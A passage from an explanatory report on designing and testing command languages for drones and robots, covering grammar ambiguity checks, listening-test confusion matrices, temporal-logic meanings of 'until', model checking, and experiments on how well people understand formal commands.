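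The third option is to generate every command up to a given length and look for duplicates. Kuhn did this for part of Attempto Controlled English (ACE), a restricted English that computers can translate into logic. The program builds sentences from their parse trees, so a sentence with two trees appears twice. *Codeco* (2011), named after Kuhn's grammar notation, reports that the program generated 2,250,869 sentences of up to ten tokens (words or punctuation marks), with no duplicates.

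That proves the tested grammar is unambiguous for sentences of up to ten tokens. But the number of sentences grows so fast with length that Kuhn used a minimal vocabulary and only 97 of the 164 rules, keeping structures that might cause complex ambiguities. The test would miss any ambiguity that requires one of the other 67 rules or more than ten tokens. *A Principled Approach to Grammars for Controlled Natural Languages and Predictive Editors* (2012) describes how Kuhn also generated sentences with his two parsers for the notation to check that both accepted the same ones. A drone team could run the same check on the parsers in the operator's tablet and the aircraft.

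| Method | If the grammar passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| LR(k) test | No command of any length has two trees | The grammar may still be unambiguous |
| Conservative checker | No command of any length has two trees | The warning may be a false alarm |
| Enumeration up to a fixed length | No command up to that length has two trees | The ambiguity is real, and the engineer has an example |

Basten and Vinju, in *Faster Ambiguity Detection by Grammar Filtering*, describe the same trade-off between exhaustive methods, which are accurate but may never finish, and approximate ones, which always finish but are less accurate. They combine the two by using an approximate check to discard grammar rules that can't contribute to an ambiguity, so the exhaustive search has fewer to examine.

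Many command languages are small enough to avoid the dilemma. If no rule can lead back to itself, the grammar has a finite number of sentence patterns, and engineers can list them all. A random sample, like the corpus Chiarella generated for Caddian, gives weaker evidence because it may miss the one faulty sequence.

### Full stops and other faults in JSwarm's notation

JSwarm, the sheepdog language for guiding swarms, is a good test case because its forms are short and published. *JSwarm* states that the language lets people and swarms communicate "without ambiguity and in a form that could be verified". The following analysis of the notation is this report's own.

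A full stop separates the fields of a JSwarm sentence, including the delay and the duration. All the published times are whole seconds, so this causes no trouble in the examples. But suppose an engineer allows fractions and writes:

`Dog1.Come((x = 40,y = 40).1.5.30).Collecting(NULL.0.20).Sheep5`

The times "1.5.30" could mean a delay of 1.5 seconds and a duration of 30 seconds, or a delay of 1 second and a duration of 5.30 seconds. The duration is how long the dog has to reach the point.

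Two rules are enough to show the fault, with d standing for any run of digits:

```
Times  → Number . Number
Number → d  |  d . d
```

Each of the two numbers can be whole or fractional, so the grammar has four parse trees, but they produce only three different strings: d.d, d.d.d and d.d.d.d. The string d.d.d appears twice because the fraction can be in either the delay or the duration. An engineer who enumerated the times would see the duplicate immediately. A search limited to whole sentences of at most ten tokens would miss it, because the published version of the sentence above, with whole seconds, has 29 tokens, counting every punctuation mark.

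The duration field has a different problem in that its meaning varies between actions. The paper translates `Sheep4.Go((x = 50,y = 70).0.50).Escape(NULL.0.30).Dog1` as an order to reach a location "within 50 s" and then escape the dog "for 30 s", so the field is a deadline for the first action and a length of time for the second. For `Dog1.Come((x = 40,y = 40).0.30)`, the paper says the dog needs to "start moving" within 30 seconds, which makes the number a deadline for leaving rather than arriving.

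`Go` can have opposite meanings. In "GO away from sheepdog" it means repulsion, but in the sentence about Sheep4 it means moving to the point (50,70). A robot that applied the first meaning to the second sentence would move away from its destination.

A grammar checker would not flag the duration field or `Go`, because each sentence has only one parse tree and the ambiguity is in what the parts mean. A designer can find such faults by listing every published translation of each word and field side by side and looking for disagreements.

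Leaving out optional parts creates more overlaps. In JSwarm, reports differ from goals only by including a time, which the paper's demonstration omits. `Dog1.Do.Driving.Herd0` could then be a goal for the dog or a report that it is already driving the herd. Knowing who sent the message doesn't show which is meant, because the dog in the demonstration announces its own goals. A pilot made a similar mistake when a controller described another aircraft as "traffic … level at 6,000" and the pilot took this as an order to descend to 6,000 feet.

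Commas cause a similar overlap. In the paper, `Foraging(1,200)` means foraging for 1,200 seconds, but commas also separate coordinates, and users choose the format of locations. Someone who wrote locations without "x =" and "y =" could read (1,200) as a place.

The paper also suggests that a message might keep its meaning if the receiver reordered the words, as happens in Jingulu. But Jingulu can mark a word's role with an ending. In the paper's example "The Sun is burning the ground", an ending on the word for the sun marks the sun as what is doing the burning. JSwarm's names have no such endings, so swapping the names in `Herd1.Do.Escape.Dog1` would make the dog escape from the herd.

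| Fault | How to find it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop as separator and decimal point | Enumerate the time fields with fractions allowed | Separate fields with semicolons |
| Duration as deadline or length of time | Compare the published translations | Use "within" for deadlines and "for" for lengths of time |
| `Go` as towards or away | Compare the published translations | Replace it with `GoTo` and `GoFrom` |
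| Goal and report written alike | Enumerate all sentence forms with optional fields left out | Start each sentence with `Goal` or `Report` |
| Comma in numbers and locations | Enumerate both formats together | Ban commas inside numbers |
| Free word order | Swap the names in each form and compare the meanings | Fix the order or mark each name's role |

With these repairs, the order to Dog 1 could read `Goal: Dog1.GoTo(x = 40,y = 40; after 1.5; within 30).Collecting(for 20).Sheep5`. It is longer, but a full stop between digits can now only be a decimal point.

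These faults don't show that JSwarm is a poor design, since they are easy to fix and some appear only if somebody extends the notation. But a checker can only test the grammar it is given. If the engineers enter a version that allows only whole seconds, the notation will pass, and the fault will go unnoticed until a user needs half a second.

### Testing a vocabulary with a confusion matrix

A parser works with symbols that have already been received correctly, so designers need listening tests to learn which spoken words people mistake for one another. The classic example is the spelling alphabet of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which begins Alfa, Bravo, Charlie. *The Evolution and Rationale of the ICAO Word-Spelling Alphabet* (Moser, 1959) describes the tests that Ohio State University ran for the US Air Force.

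Speakers from six NATO countries recorded random groups of three code words. Listeners practised for about twelve hours to get used to the words, accents and noise, then identified the words under five levels of interference. In the hardest conditions, speech was 16 decibels weaker than the noise, or about a fortieth of its power. In Moser's view, noise intensifies confusions already present between the words rather than creating new ones, so a noisy test exposes weak words faster.

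The researchers recorded the results in a confusion matrix, which has a row for each word spoken and a column for each word heard. Here is a small one with invented numbers, in which a speaker says each of three drone commands 100 times:

| Spoken | Heard "hold" | Heard "home" | Heard "climb" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hold | 80 | 18 | 2 | 80% |
| home | 6 | 92 | 2 | 92% |
| climb | 1 | 1 | 98 | 98% |
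| Heard by mistake | 7 | 19 | 4 | |

Moser calls the percentage in the last column the articulation score. The bottom row gives the confusability score, the number of times listeners heard a word when the speaker had said another. Listeners often hear "home" by mistake, which could send a drone back to base when it should have waited. A designer who looked only at articulation would miss this problem, because "home" scores well there. In the matrix, listeners hear "hold" as "home" three times as often as they hear "home" as "hold".

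The same thing happened with FOOTBALL, a candidate for the letter F. It had a slightly higher articulation score than FOXTROT, but listeners also mistook other words for it, especially HOTEL and VICTOR, so FOXTROT stayed.

The team began with the ICAO alphabet of 1952 and replaced COCA, METRO and EXTRA with CHARLIE, MIKE and X-RAY, which improved the results significantly. It then tried FOOTBALL, UNIFORM and ZEBRA. This version still beat the original but did worse than the previous one, because the new words caused more confusions than they removed, some in unexpected places. Moser compares the problem to pushing a dent out of a celluloid ball, where even a successful push leaves a small dent somewhere else. The team kept only UNIFORM from the second set. British researchers had found that people confused NECTAR with VICTOR, and after joint tests NOVEMBER replaced NECTAR.

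A team that adds a word to a command language should therefore retest the whole vocabulary. Edwards, in *Testing the November Alfa Tango Oscar Spelling Alphabet*, found that one simple way to calculate which words sound alike, without testing them, works badly. Edwards wrote each word phonetically and counted how many sounds had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn it into another. COCA and ECHO were only two changes apart, but Moser's team hadn't flagged them as a serious confusion. It had flagged FOXTROT being heard as OSCAR, though the two words are seven changes apart.

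Edwards points out that Moser doesn't report how many people took part in the listening tests or how often they heard each word, and appears to pool very different conditions. Moser attributes some of the later rise in scores to listeners having to remember one alphabet instead of two. The comparisons between alphabets are more informative than the percentages, which came from trained listeners who knew every word on the list.

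Designers can use the same method for gestures, but they need two matrices, one comparing the gesture a diver meant to make with the gesture the diver made, and another comparing the gesture made with the one the robot recognised. When Caddian's volunteers mixed up "one" and "end of communication", the mistake belonged in the first matrix. Such a mistake gives the robot the wrong command even if its camera identifies every hand shape correctly. Both matrices need a column for "no answer", because it is much safer for a robot to ask again than to guess.

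### Misunderstandings that pass every check

As with Caddian's small trials, a confusion matrix that shows no errors can't rule out rare ones. Even if listeners never mistake "hold" for "home" in 300 trials, the true error rate could be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence), which would send about ten drones home by mistake for every thousand "hold" orders.

An unambiguous grammar guarantees only that the software can read each command one way. In the repaired drone language, "climb and photograph twice" has a single parse tree, but a coordinator may still expect the drone to climb twice. The repair also makes this mistake harder to notice, because the software no longer detects an ambiguity to ask the coordinator about.

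People also have to use the vocabulary. After Tenerife, regulators refined aviation's standard phrases, which include clear words for an emergency. *Linguistics in aviation* (Seiler, 2017) describes how Avianca Flight 52 used up its reserve fuel while waiting to land in New York in 1990. The pilot asked for a "priority landing" instead of using the emergency words, and the controllers did not recognize the urgency.

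A standard phrase can mislead even when everyone hears it correctly. On 2 January 2024, a Japan Coast Guard aircraft entered a runway at Tokyo's Haneda airport and stopped in the path of a landing airliner. The collision killed five of the six people on the coast guard aircraft, and all 379 on the airliner escaped, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024). The controller had told the crew to taxi to a point just before the runway and that they were "number one", meaning first in line to depart. *Mistaking 'Number One' for 'Takeoff Clearance'*, published by Asia Business Daily, reports that the captain said this had sounded like an instruction to enter the runway.

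The wording was only one of the causes. ICAO's *Measures to Prevent Runway Incursions*, a paper from Japan, reports that the control tower didn't notice the aircraft on the runway and that the airliner's crew didn't see it until just before the collision. No grammar checker or listening test would have flagged "number one", because the captain heard the words correctly and they had one official meaning. To discover the other meaning, someone would have had to ask pilots what they would do on hearing the phrase.

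## Checking that a command's formal meaning matches what the user wants

A command can have one parse tree and one definition and still make a machine do something its user never wanted. The coordinator's order, "Drone 2, hold north of the river until Drone 1 passes", contains the word "until", which logicians define in two ways. The definitions agree whenever Drone 1 crosses the river, but when it doesn't, the order can be satisfied under one definition and violated under the other.

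### Two definitions of "until"

Engineers can write the order in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for describing how the truth of simple statements changes over time. An LTL formula is true or false of a run, which is a sequence of moments numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. This order needs two statements, h for "Drone 2 is north of the river" and p for "Drone 1 reaches the north bank".

Strong until, written h U p, is true of a run when

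∃j ≥ 0: p(j) ∧ ∀i (0 ≤ i < j → h(i))

Here p(j) means that p is true at moment j. The symbol ∃ stands for "there is", ∧ for "and", ∀ for "for every", and → for "if … then". In words, there is a moment when Drone 1 reaches the north bank, and Drone 2 is north of the river at every moment before that.

Weak until, written h W p, also allows Drone 1 never to arrive, provided that Drone 2 never leaves:

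h W p = (h U p) ∨ G h

The symbol ∨ stands for "or", and G h means that h is true at every moment.

Suppose Drone 1 develops a fault at moment 2, turns back and lands at base:

| Moment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Every later moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h (Drone 2 north of the river) | true | true | true | true | true |
| p (Drone 1 reaches the north bank) | false | false | false | false | false |

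Strong until is false of this run because p is never true. Weak until is true of it because h always is.

Weak until therefore lets Drone 2 wait forever. Strong until rules that out by requiring Drone 1 to cross eventually, but this is an odd requirement for Drone 2, which can't make Drone 1 cross. Software that plans only for Drone 2 could never guarantee success and might have to reject the order, while software that plans for both drones could satisfy it by sending Drone 1 over the river despite its fault.

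A better definition also lets Drone 2 stop waiting when its battery is down to its reserve. If b stands for that condition, the designers can use h U (p ∨ b). The battery will eventually run down to its reserve in flight, so the wait has to end, and strong and weak until are equivalent here. The designers still need a rule that sends Drone 2 home when b becomes true.

Neither kind of until requires Drone 2 to leave once Drone 1 has arrived, although an English speaker would normally expect it to. To require this, the designers could add G(p → F ¬h), where ¬ means "not" and F means "now or at some later moment". This formula means that whenever Drone 1 reaches the north bank, Drone 2 must eventually leave the north side.

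If a flight recording stops after ten minutes and Drone 1 crosses in the eleventh, strong until is false for the recording, even though Drone 2 has done nothing wrong. Engineers who test commands against recordings therefore need a third verdict besides true and false, "not yet decided".

### Model-checking the plan

One way to find such gaps is to write down what must and must not happen, then have a computer check whether the plan could break those rules. Model checking does this by automatically searching every state of a formal model of the plan for a violation.

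A toy model of the river crossing needs only twelve states. In the model, both drones fly along the same line, which the engineers divide into the south bank, the river and the north bank. Drone 1 can be in any of these three places or at base, and Drone 2 can be in any of the three, which gives 4 × 3 states. At each step Drone 1 may stay put, move one place north or return to base. Drone 2 waits on the north bank until Drone 1 gets there, then flies south.

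The engineers could check that the drones are never in the same place. The model checker would find a violation within three states:

1. Drone 1 is on the south bank and Drone 2 is on the north bank.
2. Drone 1 is over the river and Drone 2 is on the north bank.
3. Both drones are on the north bank.

Drone 2 has obeyed the order throughout. If the engineers also required Drone 2 to reach the south bank eventually, the model checker would find the run in which Drone 1 goes home and Drone 2 waits forever.

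Checking the plan against h W p would have found neither problem, because the plan satisfies that formula. The properties to check have to come from what users want to achieve, so somebody has to ask the users.

Zhao and Rozier (2012), in *Formal Specification and Verification of a Coordination Protocol*, did this for a proposed air traffic control system at NASA, in which human controllers and automatic systems share the job of keeping aircraft apart. One automatic system, on the ground, handles conflicts less than three minutes away and takes control of the aircraft if less than a minute remains. Another, on board each aircraft, handles possible collisions less than 30 seconds away, and its orders take priority over all others.

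Zhao and Rozier spent about 100 hours interviewing the system's architects and wrote two sets of properties. The first set came from the written design description and tested whether the model matched that description. The second came from the interviews and captured how the architects expected the system to behave.

Some of the faults they found were in the properties themselves. For example, one property required every alert from the ground system to clear eventually, but they had told the model checker to consider only runs in which moments without an alert keep recurring. Every alert clears in such runs, whatever the system does, so the check could not fail. They caught the mistake by testing whether each property was true of every possible system or of none.

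Another property stated that an aircraft must not carry out a controller's order after the controller has handed it over to the ground system. The model checker found a run that broke this rule, but the design permitted it, because a new order from the ground system would replace the controller's. After Zhao and Rozier had corrected the property, the model checker found a run that was a real danger:

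1. The ground system detects a conflict between Aircraft 1 and Aircraft 3 and orders only Aircraft 3 to change course.
2. Just before the ground system takes control, the controller sends an order to Aircraft 1.
3. The pilot of Aircraft 1 has received nothing with higher priority and carries out the controller's order, which may cause a new conflict with Aircraft 3.

In response, the designers added an order to "hold current route" for aircraft that don't need to change course. They made another change after model checking showed that an aircraft could obey an order that had expired while the pilot was dealing with a more urgent one. The design hadn't specified when an order stops applying, which is part of its formal meaning and easy to overlook when designers consider each command separately.

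The model contained 97 true-or-false variables, and a full check took more than nine hours. A simplified version took about half an hour, which is practical for engineers who are still changing a design. But Zhao and Rozier assumed that pilots and controllers never make mistakes and that no message is lost. Their results therefore don't cover mishearing. Checking for that requires a model of the conversation as well as the plan.

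Operators can use a model checker without writing formulas if it has a suitable interface. *An Interface for Verification and Validation of Unmanned Systems Mission Planning* (2019) describes a prototype through which operators communicate a mission's goals and constraints. In an experiment, people planned missions more accurately but more slowly with the tool than without it, and they didn't rate their workload differently. The extra time may be acceptable before take-off, but a coordinator may not have it when drones are already converging.

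### How well people read temporal logic

An interface can hide the formulas from the operator, but somebody still has to write and check them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, examined 25 papers that described temporal logic as easy for people to interpret and found that none had tested the claim on anyone besides their own authors. Many researchers have instead assumed that people can write and check formulas correctly because each symbol has a clear meaning.

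Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how people understand LTL in four rounds. In the first, 90 students wrote and answered questions, which helped the researchers identify likely mistakes. The later rounds asked participants to explain formulas in English, to write formulas for English sentences, and to judge whether a given run satisfied a formula. The questions were about simple things, such as a panel with red, green and blue lights. Even so, many answers were wrong:

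| Participants | Wrong when explaining a formula | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who knew LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who reasoned aloud | 24% | 47% |

About half of the 57 students, most of the 11 and two of the researchers confused strong until with weak until. Others believed that "Red until Green" requires the red light to go off when the green one comes on. LTL doesn't require this, but a coordinator who says "hold until" would mean something close to it.

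The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out G, the "always" operator. Suppose an engineer wants Drone 2 to return home whenever its battery is low and writes b → F home. Without G in front, the formula applies only at moment 0. If the battery is full then, the formula never requires Drone 2 to return home, even if the battery runs low later.

Familiar keywords can also cause errors. The students used a version of LTL in which "after" referred to the next moment, and some wrote it between two events, as in English. The software accepted these formulas but gave them a different meaning. Greenman and colleagues changed the keyword to "next_state" for later students, and based on their data, this seems to have helped.

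These participants answered abstract questions without the software they would normally use, and the students all came from one course at one university. But Greenman, Prasad and colleagues found similar problems in five further surveys with more than 3,000 answers, reported in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. One group of 24 people came mainly from a symposium of specialists in this kind of logic, and 34% of the formulas they wrote were wrong. Some of the group had only 15 minutes, which may have added to the errors.

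Siu and colleagues studied a question closer to the coordinator's, using signal temporal logic (STL), which adds measurements and time limits to LTL. They showed 62 adults maps of a capture-the-flag game with rules for a team of robots, and asked whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some could lose, or no plan could obey them. Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing among the three answers would have given about 33%.

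Participants' results didn't differ significantly between the formula, the English version and the decision tree, although they tended to prefer the English. They were usually right when the rules were sound and usually wrong when the rules allowed the team to lose. This may be because they looked for a single winning plan and stopped when they found one. The 13 people who knew formal methods were as confident when wrong as when right.

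A coordinator who is shown a formula and asked "Is this what you want?" will therefore probably say yes. Making people work through examples doesn't seem to be enough either. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) ran a similar game with 55 adults, some of whom had to construct example runs before judging the rules. Those who did were right 66% of the time, or 67% if software also checked their examples, against 62% for those who only judged. The differences weren't statistically significant, and constructing the examples roughly doubled the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have given 50%.

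### Translating the formula back into English

Software can also translate a formula back into English so the user can compare it with the original order. Designers can use this method whether an engineer wrote the formula or a language model produced it from speech.

Translating a formula back into English is of little use if the translation merely repeats the user's words. Suppose the software translates h U p symbol by symbol as "Drone 2 holds north of the river until Drone 1 passes". The coordinator will recognise the order and approve it without learning that "passes" means "reaches the north bank", or what happens if Drone 1 never gets there. Greenman and colleagues had the same difficulty with people, who could explain "Red U Green" as "Red is on until Green is on" without showing whether they understood it. This was one reason they also asked about runs.

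Literal translations can also be hard to follow. In *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) describe a website that generates exercises and translates formulas into English for them. The website has readable phrases for common patterns but translates other formulas piece by piece, producing sentences such as "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds". Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that such wording is confusing.

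A more useful back-translation would replace each word with its definition and add the consequences. For the version with weak until, it could read:

"Drone 2 may fly anywhere north of the river. Once Drone 1 reaches the north bank, Drone 2 may leave but doesn't have to. If Drone 1 never gets there, Drone 2 will stay until its battery is empty."

This is too long to read during an urgent search, but the designers could write a text like it for each command and test it on users before anyone flies. The English versions in Siu and colleagues' experiment kept the formulas' structure, so the poor results don't show how well people would understand a list of consequences.

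The back-translation should also be independent of the original translation. If an engineer accidentally swaps the definitions of two commands in a table, and the software uses that table in both directions, the errors cancel out and the English looks correct even though the formal command is wrong.

### Showing users where two meanings differ

Users don't have to read a formula if they can judge what the drone does. If two candidate meanings aren't equivalent, at least one run satisfies one but not the other. Software can find such a run and ask the user whether it is acceptable.

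Two runs are enough to distinguish four possible meanings of the coordinator's order. In both runs, Drone 2 stays north of the river for the rest of the flight. Drone 1 turns back in Run A and crosses the river in Run B.

| Meaning | Formula | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 must arrive; Drone 2 may stay afterwards | h U p | not allowed | allowed |
| Drone 1 need not arrive; Drone 2 may stay afterwards | h W p | allowed | allowed |
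| Drone 1 must arrive; Drone 2 must then leave | (h U p) ∧ G(p → F ¬h) | not allowed | not allowed |
| Drone 1 need not arrive; Drone 2 must leave if it does | (h W p) ∧ G(p → F ¬h) | allowed | not allowed |

A coordinator who accepts Run A and rejects Run B has picked the last meaning without seeing any logic. But someone might reject Run A because Drone 1 broke down, even though Drone 2 did nothing wrong, so "Did Drone 2 do what you wanted it to do?" is a better question than "Is this a good outcome?"

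*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) automates this method for much larger sets of candidates. The software starts with all formulas up to a certain size that fit the user's answers so far. It compares its current best guess with a rival, finds a run on which they disagree, and asks the user to accept or reject that run. It discards every formula that conflicts with the answer. If no run separates the two formulas, they are equivalent, and the software drops the rival without asking.

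In one example, a robot picks up and delivers objects. The user wants a delivery after every pickup, with no second pickup in between. At one stage, the software's best guess requires only that a delivery follow each pickup, so it shows the user a run with two pickups and then a delivery. The user rejects the run, and the software switches to the correct formula. The process took 16 answers with a plain-language hint and 20 without it. The 16 include one answer about each of the two runs the software started with.

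Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas, with up to 5.1 million candidates. When the software compared all rival formulas, it found every target and needed an average of 6.2 answers beyond the initial ten. That is a reasonable amount of work for people designing a command, but too much for someone giving an order in flight.

The user in these tests was a computer program that always answered correctly. If a real user gave one wrong answer, the software would discard the right formula. The method also fails if the intended meaning isn't among the candidates. Still, users don't have to approve or reject a specification as a whole, which avoids a weakness that Siu and colleagues found. They recommend a similar approach, in which users choose among several specifications and see example runs.

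Engineers can also use example runs to check their own formulas. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that generates an example satisfying a formula so that the person who wrote the formula can compare the example with what they meant. The paper's authors found the tool useful even though they already knew logic, but they based this on their own experience, not an experiment.

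### Shattuck's test of army orders

Accepting or rejecting runs helps users choose among meanings already identified. To discover others, designers can describe an unexpected situation and ask users what the machine should do. US Army commanders address the same problem with human subordinates by adding a statement of intent to their orders. It gives the purpose of the operation and the result they want, so that subordinates can act sensibly when the plan no longer fits.

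Shattuck, in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, tested how well this works in four active-duty battalions. The study went as follows:

1. Each battalion commander received an order from brigade level to defend an area and prepare to counterattack. The commander and staff had a week to write the battalion's own order, including a statement of intent.
2. Four company commanders in each battalion had another week to write their orders, which they then briefed back to the battalion commander.
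3. An investigator read the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies couldn't complete their tasks but could still achieve the battalion commander's wider aims. In the other, they had finished easily and had to decide what to do next.
4. The battalion commanders said how they expected their company commanders to respond to each report.
5. The company commanders said what they would do, and the battalion commanders judged whether this matched their intent.

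Four battalions, with four company commanders each and two reports per commander, gave 32 episodes. The battalion commanders judged that the response matched their intent in 17 of them, or 53%. In three of the 17, the match was a coincidence, because the company commander had misinterpreted the available information and happened to choose the same action. In another three of the 17, the response differed substantially from what the battalion commander had expected, but the commander accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Excluding these six leaves 11 matches, or 34%. Shattuck gives both percentages, so accounts that quote 34% are using the stricter count.

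The statements of intent contained enough information to answer both reports, but the company commanders who failed generally didn't refer to them. Some stuck to their assigned task after events had made it obsolete, and others waited for more information before acting. In some cases the two levels of command disagreed about what a standard term meant. Shattuck gives "delay" as an example of a term that could lead to a wrong decision this way. How long a company commander had worked for the same battalion commander, which ranged from a week to 21 months, made no clear difference.

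The sample is small, and the 32 episodes are not independent, because those within a battalion share a commander and an order. The percentages may not hold for other units. But all the company commanders had briefed their plans back beforehand, and many mismatches were still discovered only when the situation changed.

### Using the same test on a machine

A drone team could copy most of Shattuck's design. Coordinators would give the order to hold and then read two reports. In one, Drone 1 has turned back with a fault. In the other, Drone 1 has crossed within seconds and has already searched the area where Drone 2 was due to go. The coordinators would write down what Drone 2 should do in each case before seeing what it did in a simulator. Otherwise they might talk themselves into accepting its behaviour, as some battalion commanders apparently did. For the same reason, the team should decide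 in advance what counts as a match.

Coincidences are easier to detect with a machine than with people. Suppose the coordinators want Drone 2 to go home when Drone 1 turns back, and Drone 2 does. The team can read the log to find out whether Drone 2 responded to Drone 1's fault or had a low battery. They can also repeat the test with a full battery, whereas company commanders would remember a report they had already answered. Once the coordinators have stated a general rule, a simulator can test it in thousands of situations.

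The comparison fails because a company commander can read a statement of purpose and work out a new plan from it, while a drone that only executes formal commands can't. If Drone 2 waits forever after Drone 1 has turned back, it is following its command as defined. To prevent this, the designers have to change the definition, add a default or have the drone request new orders. Adding "we want to avoid a collision" to the order would make no difference unless the software can use that information.

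Coordinators may also disagree with one another. Shattuck compared each company commander with one superior and treated the superior's expectation as correct. A command language has many users but only one definition for each command. If half the coordinators expect Drone 2 to resume its search when Drone 1 turns back and the other half expect it to go home, no single definition of "hold until" will match what they all want. The designers could provide two commands, or require the coordinator to say what should happen if Drone 1 never passes.

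## Testing whether operators understand the commands

Suppose the designers decide that the coordinator's order, "Drone 2, hold north of the river until Drone 1 passes," lets Drone 2 fly anywhere north of the river until Drone 1 has flown past it, after which Drone 2 resumes its search. If Drone 2's battery runs down to the reserve first, it flies home. The designers still don't know whether coordinators understand the order this way. To find out, they need a comprehension test, an experiment that measures how accurately and how fast people understand commands.

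### Choosing the people and the commands

Participants should resemble the people who will use the language. Under ISO's *Graphical symbols* (2001), an earlier edition of ISO 9186, the international standard for testing symbols, the people who judge a symbol should match its eventual users in age, sex, education, occupation, cultural background and, where relevant, physical ability. First language matters too. Kuhn cites two studies in which a simplified English for technical manuals improved comprehension, especially for non-native speakers. A test on native speakers alone could therefore miss the users who have the most trouble.

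Testers should ask participants what they have done as well as how experienced they are. In a study by Siu and colleagues, some participants counted everyday arithmetic as knowledge of formal logic, and the researchers lowered those participants' experience ratings after reading their explanations.

Test participants should get the same training as real operators. If coordinators will take a two-hour course once a year, participants should take the same course, and some should sit the test eleven months later, because understanding is at its best straight after the course.

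Choosing which commands to test is harder, because the common ones are often not the dangerous ones. Suppose 1 order in 500 is an emergency landing. A test of 500 orders drawn at random from flight logs would contain about one. If coordinators misunderstand 2% of routine orders and 10% of emergency landing orders, the overall error rate is 0.998 × 2% + 0.002 × 10%, or about 2.02%, which is barely above the routine rate. Test designers can instead use two sets of questions, one drawn from the logs to estimate the everyday error rate and one written to include a fixed number of trials for each dangerous command. They should report the two results separately.

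The order of the questions should vary, because practice can otherwise distort the results, as it may have done in Caddian's test on land. The 2014 edition of ISO's *Graphical symbols* requires at least ten different random orders for every 50 test booklets.

### Scoring the answers

A coordinator who misunderstands an order may waste a few minutes or cause a collision, and a single percentage of correct answers doesn't show how serious the errors are. Here is how testers might score some answers to the question "What will Drone 2 do after this order?"

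| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| "It can go anywhere north of the river until Drone 1 has flown past, then it carries on searching." | Correct |
| "It waits north of the river until Drone 1 has flown past, then it goes home." | Harmless error, since the coordinator at worst sends an unnecessary order |
| "It hovers over one spot." | Critical confusion, since the coordinator might send another aircraft through airspace that Drone 2 can enter |
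| "I don't know." | No answer, since a coordinator who knows this can ask |

A critical confusion is a misreading that would lead to a dangerous action. Testers should decide which misreadings are critical before they see any answers. ISO's *Procedures for the development and testing of public information symbols* (1989) similarly separated wrong answers from answers opposite to the intended meaning. Three judges sorted the answers independently, then discussed any disagreements.

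Testers should score response time separately from accuracy because operators can interpret two commands equally accurately but need more thought for one of them. They should report response times separately for right and wrong answers, since quick guesses would otherwise make a command look easy. They should also report each person's results. In *Human Understanding of Controlled Natural Language in Simulated Tactical Environments*, Zaroukian found that an average of about 75% correct hid a number of participants who did no better than chance.

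Open answers are slow to score, but they reveal misunderstandings that the designers hadn't thought of. Once the designers have collected enough of these misunderstandings, they can write a multiple-choice test. Greenman and colleagues describe the concept inventory, a questionnaire in which each wrong option matches a particular misconception. If children misread × as a plus sign, for instance, 7 should be an option for 4 × 3. In the drone test, "it hovers over one spot" should be an option for every question about holding.

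### Reading tests and production tests

In a reading test, participants see a command and say what the machine will do. In a production test, they see a goal and choose or write a command that achieves it. Operators need both skills because they must give commands and also understand the machine's reports and one another's commands.

People often read a language better than they write it. Greenman and colleagues' students got about twice as many answers wrong when writing formulas as when explaining them. Attempto Controlled English (ACE) may show a similar gap. Kuhn and Bergel (2013), in *Verifiable Source Code Documentation in Controlled Natural Language*, cite two experiments in which 26 people wrote ACE statements with an editor's help, and 78% to 81% of the statements were correct and sensible. In a separate reading experiment, participants judged more than 90% of ACE statements correctly.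 The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but a gap in this direction is plausible because a writer has to remember which words exist and notice when a condition is missing, while a reader only has to interpret the words given.

Operators can also pass a test of giving commands in a language but fail a test of reading it. For example, a coordinator who gives the same three orders correctly every day might still misread a report that Drone 2 is "holding".

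The instructions in a production test shouldn't give away the answer. Participants told to "make Drone 2 hold until Drone 1 passes" can copy the command from the instructions. A better version would be "Drone 1 is about to cross the river along Drone 2's path. Prevent a collision without ending Drone 2's search." The testers can then run each participant's command in a simulator and score the outcome, which allows for solutions they didn't expect.

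### Kuhn's diagrams

Testers could check whether people understand a sentence by asking them to pick the right paraphrase. In a test of Rabbit, another controlled English, researchers showed participants a statement and four possible paraphrases in ordinary English. Kuhn (2009), in *How to Evaluate Controlled Natural Languages*, objects that participants may misread the paraphrase in the same way as the original, and that they may find the matching sentence by its wording without understanding either.

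Kuhn replaced the paraphrases with diagrams called ontographs. Each has a legend, which explains the symbols, and a small world of people and objects joined by arrows. Participants read a sentence and decide whether it is true of that world. They can't match words, because the world is in pictures. Here is a simple version for drones:

```
Drones: D1, D2, D3          Hikers: Ana, Ben

D1 ---watches---> Ana
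D2 ---watches---> Ana
```

| Sentence | Correct answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| D1 does not watch Ben. | True | There is no arrow from D1 to Ben |
| Every hiker is watched by a drone. | False | No drone watches Ben |
| D3 watches nothing but hikers. | True | D3 watches nothing at all |

The diagram describes a closed world, where anything it doesn't show is false, so the notation needs no symbol for "not". It also can't express "every" or "some", since each arrow joins one individual to another. With such a limited notation, participants have little to misread in the diagram itself, so most errors should come from the sentences.

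In the first experiment, 15 people who weren't experts in knowledge representation judged 40 ACE sentences, ten for each of four diagrams, with five minutes per diagram. The first diagram showed only individuals and their types. The others also showed relations and came with more complex sentences, such as ones that restricted how many relations an individual could have. Participants' only training in ACE was being told that "something" could refer to a person or an object.

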